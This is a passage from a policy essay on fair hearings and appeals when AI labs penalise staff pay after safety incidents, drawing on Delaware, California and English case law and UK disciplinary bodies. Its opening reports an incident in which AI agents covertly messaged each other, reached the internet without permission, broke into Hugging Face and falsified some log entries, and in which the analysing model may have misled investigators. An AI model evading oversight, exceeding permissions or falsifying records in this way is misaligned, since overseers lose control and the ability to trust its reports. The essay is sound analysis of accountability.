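The outsiders had good access by the industry's standards. According to METR (2026), OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 records of individual AI agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. They could request data but not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted every important removal.

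Even these experts could not read most of the logs. Many records were millions of words or word fragments long, so they analysed them with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had misled them. Roughly 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, mostly as obvious small tests. A deciding body that relied on such logs to take $1 million from someone would need a person to check the crucial entries against another source.

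The outside investigation would not support a penalty for any individual, and Wijk and colleagues did not intend it to. Their seven questions were about the models, and their scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of the company's own investigation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) comes closer to questions of fault but names no employee. In late May, one team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI fixed some security flaws and resumed testing. Those leading that response did not know about the agents' message board or realise how significant their communication was. OpenAI concluded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

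That is the wrong test for a pay penalty, though it may be a sensible lesson for the company. To penalise someone on the team that saw the signs in May, a deciding body would need to know what that person understood then, whom they told and what the rules required. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a test. This suggests the earlier rules left room for doubt. The main question about whoever approved the restart in July would be whether they should have asked what other teams had seen.

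OpenAI also reported that the monitoring system it had in late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This doesn't show that an engineer in early July had an equally good monitor available and carelessly left it off.

Korbak and colleagues, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that internal policies were still "being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, anyone judging whether the researchers had shared too much with outsiders would have to establish what the policy was on the date of each message.

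According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. Such investigations would help explain why a model misbehaved, but deciding a pay penalty would also require records of approvals, staff messages and old versions of the rules. Public authorities may get some of these records by subpoena. CyberScoop reported that Alabama's attorney general had issued one to OpenAI.

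### Supplying expertise without handing over the decision

A technical assessor advises the people who decide but has no vote. English judges have long used assessors in cases about collisions at sea. Experienced mariners advise on seamanship, and the judge decides who was at fault. A lay panel at an AI lab could ask an assessor whether a competent engineer would have tested a particular connection before approving a change. The lab's safety staff could help the assessor find the right logs, but they are a poor choice to make the judgement itself because they have conflicts of interest.

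Assessors could also review the engineer's decision without knowing the outcome. The lab could give five assessors the engineer's change request as it stood before the test, mixed with nine others that had caused no trouble, and ask which they would have approved. If four of the five would have approved the engineer's change, the panel could hardly call it careless. Paying each assessor $5,000 for a day's work would cost the lab $25,000.

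Blind review would suit near misses best, because outsiders are less likely to have heard of them. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, most of the few hundred people qualified to assess the case would recognise it. Whoever prepares the case file could also distort the reviewers' judgement by leaving out a warning the engineer had received, so the lab's managers should not prepare it.

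A written record of what people knew at the time would help any deciding body, expert or not. Before each risky test, the engineer could note the main dangers, the checks completed, which version of the rules applied and a rough probability of escape. A single escape would not prove a 1% estimate wrong, but ten escapes in 200 tests that an engineer had rated at 1% would suggest overconfidence, since about two would be expected.

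People who know that a committee may read their notes will write some of them defensively, perhaps listing 30 dangers so nobody can say they missed one. A short form limited to three main risks would make that harder. The lab would also have to store the record where neither the models nor the staff involved could change it.

A panel could instead include an expert as a full member, as OpenAI's safety committee does. An expert member can raise a question nobody thought to ask an assessor. But two lay members might defer to the expert, who would then decide the case alone. An expert member also learns the outcome along with everyone else, and gives advice in private, where the engineer can't hear it.

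For most cases, a lay panel with blind assessors and a good written record seems better, though it would still miss whatever nobody wrote down. If a manager told an engineer in a corridor to skip a check, the logs would show only that the engineer skipped it, and the panel would have to hear about the instruction from the engineer.

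## What hearing and appeal an employee is owed

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement and warned that they could lose their vested equity if they refused. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to the original news report quoted in Willison (2024).

The news site Vox, which broke the story, then published documents showing how OpenAI had pressed people to sign. In two cases the company gave a former employee seven days to accept a long, complex agreement. One person asked for another week to review it and got a reply repeating the deadline. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative answered that not signing "could impact your equity". When a third refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI warned that it could shut him out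 of its tender offers, the occasional chances for a private company's staff to sell their shares.

In April 2023, Sam Altman signed documents that let OpenAI cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". As Vox describes these clauses, the company did not have to show misconduct or hear from the employee first.

Altman apologised. He wrote that he had not known about the exit terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the ban on criticism and released most former staff from it. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it also promised not to cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

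Most of the former employees had given in by then. OpenAI got their silence without cancelling any shares, so there was no penalty to appeal. Managers could misuse an AI lab's penalty scheme in the same way by hinting at a penalty in private. To prevent this, the lab could allow only the deciding body to raise the possibility of a penalty, require it to do so in writing, and forbid it to drop a case in exchange for silence.

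The risk of such abuse is a good reason to give employees a hearing and an appeal. But both take time and money, and rich executives are best able to exploit the delay. The law only partly settles what process employees are owed.

### Plans that make the committee's decision final

American law gives private employees no general right to a hearing. Most employers can dismiss staff at any time for any lawful reason, and an employee's protection against losing equity comes largely from the contract. Share plans often weaken that protection by making a board committee's decisions "final and binding".

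Jason Terrell, a former director of the drug company Kiromic, challenged a clause that sent disputes about his contract's meaning to a committee of Kiromic's own directors. His case reached the Delaware Supreme Court as *Jason Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2023). Terrell believed he held options on about a million shares from two early grants, but Kiromic argued that a sentence in a third grant had cancelled them. The committee took four months, ruled for the company and gave no reasons. A lower court dismissed Terrell's case a week later.

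The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. It held that the committee could rule first, but a court must then interpret the contract without deferring to the directors. Kiromic had conceded that, on its view, a court could do nothing even if the committee defied clear Delaware law. The judges replied that this would let conflicted directors favour the company "with impunity".

Terrell's case was about what a contract meant, but employees have less protection on questions of fact. When a contract appoints an expert to settle a factual question, courts generally accept the expert's answer unless they find fraud, bad faith or a mistake. A lab could argue that this rule covers whether an engineer skipped a check. The engineer could reply that directors who have never tested a model lack the expertise to decide that.

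Courts review an arbitrator's decision less closely than an expert's, but the Delaware Supreme Court treated rules that let each side present its case as a defining feature of arbitration. A lab that wanted an outside panel's decision to be final would therefore have to let the employee present their case. California adds conditions when an employer requires staff to arbitrate claims under employment statutes, including a neutral arbitrator, adequate access to evidence and a written decision.

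Later Delaware cases show other ways a finality clause can fail. The law firm Young Conaway (2024) summarises one in which the energy company Vivint Solar cancelled an employee's share awards. The judge ruled for the employee after a trial. The compensation committee had never made the decision to cancel the awards, so the judge did not have to decide whether a "final and binding" clause required her to defer to it. A lab might have the same problem if its managers cancelled shares and then cited the committee's authority.

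In the Delaware Supreme Court's *Village Practice Management Company, LLC v. Ryan West* (2025), a healthcare company declared that West, a former senior vice-president, had forfeited his vested units by joining an alleged competitor. Its plan made the committee's decisions "conclusive and binding on all persons". The court held that this general wording did not clearly take disputes away from the courts, so West did not have to go to the committee first. It also found the forfeiture terms ambiguous and sent the case back, so West had not yet won.

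Such rights take so long to use that few engineers would pursue them to recover $150,000. Terrell sued in March 2021. In *Jason Terrell v. Kiromic Biopharma, Inc* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery decided that the committee had no authority over the disputed document, but that Terrell had given up his options anyway. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling too in January 2025 because the wording was ambiguous, which left the dispute unresolved after nearly four years.

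### A company that decides and keeps the money

When a lab cancels an employee's unvested shares, its other shareholders own slightly more of the company. The lab therefore gains a little from each such penalty.

The US Supreme Court considered a larger conflict of this kind in Metropolitan Life v. Glenn (2008). Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee, had a serious heart condition. The insurer MetLife both judged claims under Sears's disability plan and paid them. It paid Glenn for two years and encouraged her to tell the Social Security Administration that she could not work at all. The agency agreed, and MetLife received three-quarters of her backdated benefits. MetLife then decided that she could do sedentary work and stopped paying her.

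The court held that MetLife had a conflict of interest, but that this alone did not invalidate its decision. A judge should weigh the conflict alongside other factors, and it can decide a close case. It matters more if the company has a history of biased decisions. It may hardly matter if the company separates the people who judge claims from those who manage its finances, or penalises inaccurate decisions whichever side they favour. Glenn won partly because MetLife had not given its own experts all the medical evidence.

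The case arose under a federal law on employee benefit plans that generally does not cover ordinary share awards, so a court would not have to apply the ruling to malus. A lab could still copy the safeguards. It could also avoid profiting from a penalty by giving the value of any cancelled shares to an unrelated charity. The sum would hardly matter to the company if it penalised one engineer, but it might for a team of 40.

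### Using a safety report to penalise someone

English courts look closely at how an employer reached its decision. Renford Braganza, chief engineer of an oil tanker that BP managed, disappeared in the middle of the North Atlantic one night in May 2009. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own "wilful act".

BP set up an inquiry to see whether it could improve its systems. The inquiry listed six factors that pointed to suicide and concluded that the employee had most likely jumped overboard. A BP manager accepted the report, made no inquiries of his own and refused to pay.

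In *Braganza v BP Shipping Limited and another* (2015), three of the five UK Supreme Court judges found for the widow of an employee whose death the company had attributed to suicide. They held that an employer with a contractual power to make such a decision must use it rationally, in good faith and for the purpose the contract intended, and that a court can examine the process as well as the result. The manager who made the decision should not simply have adopted a report written for another purpose. He also needed cogent evidence before concluding that the death was suicide, because suicide is so unlikely in itself.

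An AI lab's incident report would usually have the same limitation. Investigators want to know how a model escaped so that they can fix the test environment, and they may write "the engineer disabled a safeguard" without asking whether the engineer had permission. A remuneration committee that copied this sentence into a penalty decision would repeat the BP manager's mistake.

Cogent evidence was needed because suicide was so improbable, not because of how much the finding would cost the family. So a $1 million penalty would not by itself raise the standard. Accusing an engineer of releasing a model on purpose probably would, because engineers very rarely do that.

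Under Braganza, a court cannot overturn an employer's decision merely because it disagrees with it. The two dissenting judges accepted much the same test but thought BP had enough evidence to pass it. Addleshaw Goddard's *Bonus discretion post Braganza* describes a case in which the High Court rejected a banker's claim because he could not show that no rational bank would have treated him as his did. He had challenged the outcome rather than the process. An engineer would probably do better by showing that the committee had ignored the manager's messages than by arguing that $300,000 was too much.

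The ruling would help staff at a lab's British subsidiary only if English law governed the relevant contract. Share awards from an American parent company often come under American law.

### Why malus is legally easier than clawback

Malus is easier than clawback in law as well as in practice, especially in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), a stockbroker had chosen to take 5% of his pay as discounted company shares, which would vest if he stayed for two years. He resigned in 1996 and lost 82 shares. He argued that Citigroup had kept wages it owed him. The California Supreme Court disagreed, because he had agreed to earn the shares by staying and then left.

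The California Supreme Court also treated the restricted shares as wages. Section 221 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to take back wages already paid, so an employee facing clawback of vested shares could argue that the lab was breaking the law. An employee with options might not have that argument. According to CalChamber's *Stock Options Are Not “Wages” in California* (2024), a California court ruled that options are not wages, partly because their value moves unpredictably with the market. Anthropic's staff held large amounts of both options and other awards when the company listed, so two colleagues who made the same mistake could have different protection.

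Schachter does not settle every malus case, because the employee in that case had resigned, whereas a lab would be taking shares from people who had stayed and done the work. The court said that a plan's terms determine when an employee has earned an award, so a clear malus clause in the original grant would probably hold. A lab that added the penalty after the incident would be in a much weaker position. The court also said that someone dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to a proportionate part of a promised bonus.

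A lab that claws back pay also has to sue if the employee refuses to return the money. The employee may have paid nearly half the value of the shares in tax when they vested, and would then have to try to recover it from the tax authorities. OpenAI told staff in 2024 that it would "never" take away vested equity, so it would have to break that promise to claw back shares covered by it, even for a serious safety failure.

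Financial Regulation International's *Enforcement of malus and clawback provisions* observes that such terms work only if companies can enforce them in practice. Employees can challenge malus too, and the Swiss courts took over three years to settle whether the government could cancel unpaid Credit Suisse bonuses. But with malus, the lab keeps the shares during the dispute, and the employee has to go to court to get them. A fair hearing before the decision therefore matters more to an employee facing malus than to one facing clawback.

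A lab could avoid this procedure by dismissing the employee. If it had to hold a hearing before cancelling 10% of an engineer's unvested shares, but could dismiss the engineer and cancel all the unvested shares without a hearing, an impatient manager would choose dismissal. The lab should therefore have to hold the same hearing before cancelling the unvested equity of anyone it dismisses over a safety failure, even if the dismissal takes effect at once.

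### When a pay penalty counts as retaliation

Suppose the engineer in the invented case also sent the warning to the chief executive. After the model reaches the internet, the lab takes $1 million from the engineer for approving the change. The engineer may deserve the penalty, or the chief executive may be taking revenge for the warning.

California's SB 53 bars labs from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they raise concerns with their managers, certain colleagues who can investigate, or the authorities. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

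An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to the penalty. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty for legitimate reasons anyway. If the last five engineers who skipped the same check lost $50,000 each, the lab would struggle to explain why this engineer lost $1 million. The lab would have a better defence if the report was anonymous and the deciding body did not know who made it.

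The Act may not protect an engineer who builds models but has no role in managing risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and a flaw in one test environment might fall well short of that. The Act also does not protect someone for taking a concern to a journalist or to an outside evaluator such as METR.

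California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees, but it mainly protects them when they report suspected lawbreaking. SB 53 allows fines against a lab that breaks its own published safety framework, so an employee who reports such a breach might be protected, but many internal rules are not in any published framework. At a listed company such as Anthropic, federal law also protects staff who report suspected securities fraud, which might include lying to investors about a safety failure.

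Courts would often have to choose between two plausible explanations. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputes (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A hearing might not have reconciled these accounts, but it would have required OpenAI to put its allegations to the researchers. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI never raised one of those allegations.

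A lab could have an outside lawyer look for signs of retaliation before anyone imposes a penalty. The lawyer would check whether the employee had raised a concern, who knew about it, and whether the investigation began before or after the employee raised it. To protect the employee's anonymity, the lawyer could tell the deciding body only whether there were signs of retaliation.

### Keeping the investigator, the judge and the appeal apart

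In British medicine and financial regulation, different people handle the investigation, the decision and the appeal, so nobody judges a case they built.

The General Medical Council (GMC) investigates complaints about doctors. Since 2012 a separate body, the Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, has run the hearings. A tribunal normally has three members, including at least one doctor and one non-doctor. It decides what happened, then whether the doctor's fitness to practise is impaired, and finally what to do about it. The doctor can appeal to the High Court within 28 days.

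A tribunal can also suspend a doctor during an investigation, but it has to review the suspension at regular intervals. A lab could apply a similar rule to frozen shares, ending a freeze after three months unless somebody outside the investigation agreed to renew it.

The separation is limited, because the tribunal service is legally a committee of the GMC, which also funds it. But its tribunals sometimes disagree with the investigators. In 2017 one suspended Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, for a year after a jury convicted her of manslaughter over the death of a six-year-old boy. The tribunal took account of wider failings at her hospital. The GMC wanted her struck off and persuaded the High Court to do it, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension in August 2018. She got the lighter penalty because the investigators did not have the final say, though their appeal kept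 her case going for another year.

At Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a Regulatory Decisions Committee decides contested disciplinary cases, such as that of Jes Staley, the former Barclays chief executive. Apart from the chair, its members are not FCA staff, and the FCA's board can remove them only for misconduct or incapacity. The committee has its own lawyers, who do not work on the investigations.

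If the committee thinks a case is strong enough, it sends the person a warning notice with reasons. The person can see the evidence behind it and material that might undermine it, and has at least 14 days to reply. Once the committee decides, the person has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears the evidence afresh and can consider evidence the committee never saw.

An appeal of this kind protects an employee much better than a court applying Braganza, which asks only whether a decision was rational. Two committees could rationally disagree about whether an engineer was careless. The Upper Tribunal would decide which was right, while the court might have to accept either conclusion.

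### The engineer's case from notice to appeal

An AI lab has no tribunal of its own, but it could divide the work among its existing bodies and bring in outsiders for the rest.

| Role | Who could fill it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Safety staff in minor cases, or someone from a shared fund when an executive is involved | Staff answer to the chief executive, and outsiders need access to records |
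| Technical adviser | Outside assessors who do not know the outcome | They may recognise a famous incident |
| Deciding body for ordinary staff | The remuneration committee | Directors may know little about testing models |
| Deciding body for executives | An outside panel, or people chosen by a body like Anthropic's trust | The lab has to give them the power in advance |
| Appeal body | Independent arbitrators | They are expensive |
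| Outside check | A regulator that can inspect the files | No AI regulator currently has this job |

Suppose $250,000 of the engineer's $2 million of unvested equity vests every three months, and the lab's rules cap the penalty for a careless approval at $1 million. The lab would not need to freeze any equity at first, because after a year the engineer would still have $1 million unvested, enough to cover the largest penalty. It would need a freeze only if the case lasted more than a year or the share price fell sharply.

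An investigator from the shared fund establishes the basic facts within 30 days. The engineer then receives a written notice that identifies the change, the date it was approved, the rule in force that day and the largest possible penalty. A vague charge such as "poor safety judgement" would be almost impossible to answer.

**Access to evidence.** The engineer gets the logs and messages the investigator relied on and any evidence in the engineer's favor, including the manager's deadline and the warning to the chief executive. Some records might reveal how to break out of the lab's test environment, so the engineer's lawyer might have to sign a confidentiality agreement and read them at the lab. The lab should not be able to use evidence that nobody on the engineer's side has seen.

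The engineer has 21 days to respond in writing and can then speak to the remuneration committee. The engineer admits skipping a check but says the manager told them in a corridor to leave it until the following week. The manager denies this. The committee hears both of them and lets the engineer's lawyer question the manager. A colleague remembers the engineer complaining about the instruction that afternoon, and the committee believes the engineer.

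Two weeks later, the committee explains in writing which facts it accepted and why. It finds that the engineer knew the check was compulsory and could have refused or asked the safety staff. It also records that four of five outside assessors would not have approved the change without the check. An employee can't usefully appeal a decision that gives no reasons, such as the directors' ruling in Terrell's case.

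In this example, which uses invented figures, the committee sets a proportionate penalty for an engineer who knowingly skipped a compulsory check. It starts at $400,000, the lab's usual figure for this when no harm results. It halves that because the engineer's manager applied pressure, then takes a quarter off the remainder because the engineer reported the mistake within an hour. That leaves $150,000, or 7.5% of the engineer's unvested equity. Publishing the starting point and the reasons for changing it would help employees tell whether the lab was treating them like their colleagues.

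The engineer has 28 days to appeal to an independent arbitrator, who can look at the facts again, hear new evidence and reduce the penalty. The arbitrator can't increase it, because fear of a larger penalty might stop people from appealing. If the arbitrator takes 45 days, the whole case lasts about four and a half months.

The manager and the chief executive go through the same steps, except that an outside panel decides the chief executive's case. The same investigator covers all three people, so that nobody can give the committee and the panel different accounts. If the panel clears the chief executive, someone other than the chief executive's colleagues should also be able to appeal. A body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee could do that, much as the GMC can challenge a tribunal decision it considers too lenient.

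### What a fair procedure costs

The engineer's lawyer might cost $40,000, three days of expert and staff time $30,000, and the arbitrator $50,000. The total of $120,000, which excludes the investigation, would be almost as much as the penalty. If employees had to pay for their own lawyers, many would accept an unfair penalty of $30,000 because fighting it would cost more. The lab could pay a fixed amount towards each employee's legal advice. For penalties below $50,000, it could offer a shorter procedure with a written reply and a review by one outsider.

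A chief executive with $20 billion could easily spend $5 million on lawyers to challenge the panel's members, demand millions of messages and ask for repeated postponements, using rights meant to protect people like the engineer. A lab could set a fixed timetable, limit how many documents each side can request and let the panel rule even if someone refuses to take part. But a court might overturn the penalty if these limits left the chief executive no real chance to respond.

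Delay hurts people who turn out to be innocent. An employee with only $250,000 left to vest might have all of it frozen, and its value could fall by $75,000 before the arbitrator cleared them. The lab could make up the loss, which would also give it a reason to finish the case quickly.

Confidentiality is harder to get right. Doctors' tribunals normally sit in public, and the FCA usually publishes its final decisions, so outsiders can see whether senior people get lighter treatment. An AI lab could not hold public hearings about how a model escaped without helping others to repeat it, and naming a junior engineer who made one mistake could end their career. The lab could publish short anonymous summaries, although a senior executive would still be recognisable. Even when it keeps a case secret, the lab should not stop the employee from talking to a regulator, a lawyer or the board. Requiring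 employees to promise silence to get their shares back would work much like OpenAI's old exit agreement.

Dividing the work among several bodies can also leave nobody responsible for the result. The investigator may say they only gathered facts, the committee may say it relied on the investigator, and the arbitrator may say they respected the committee's judgement. BP's manager similarly accepted the inquiry's view of how Braganza died. To avoid this, each committee member could sign a statement that they had read the engineer's reply and reached their own conclusion. The arbitrator could also be required to decide whether the committee was right, not just whether its decision was reasonable.
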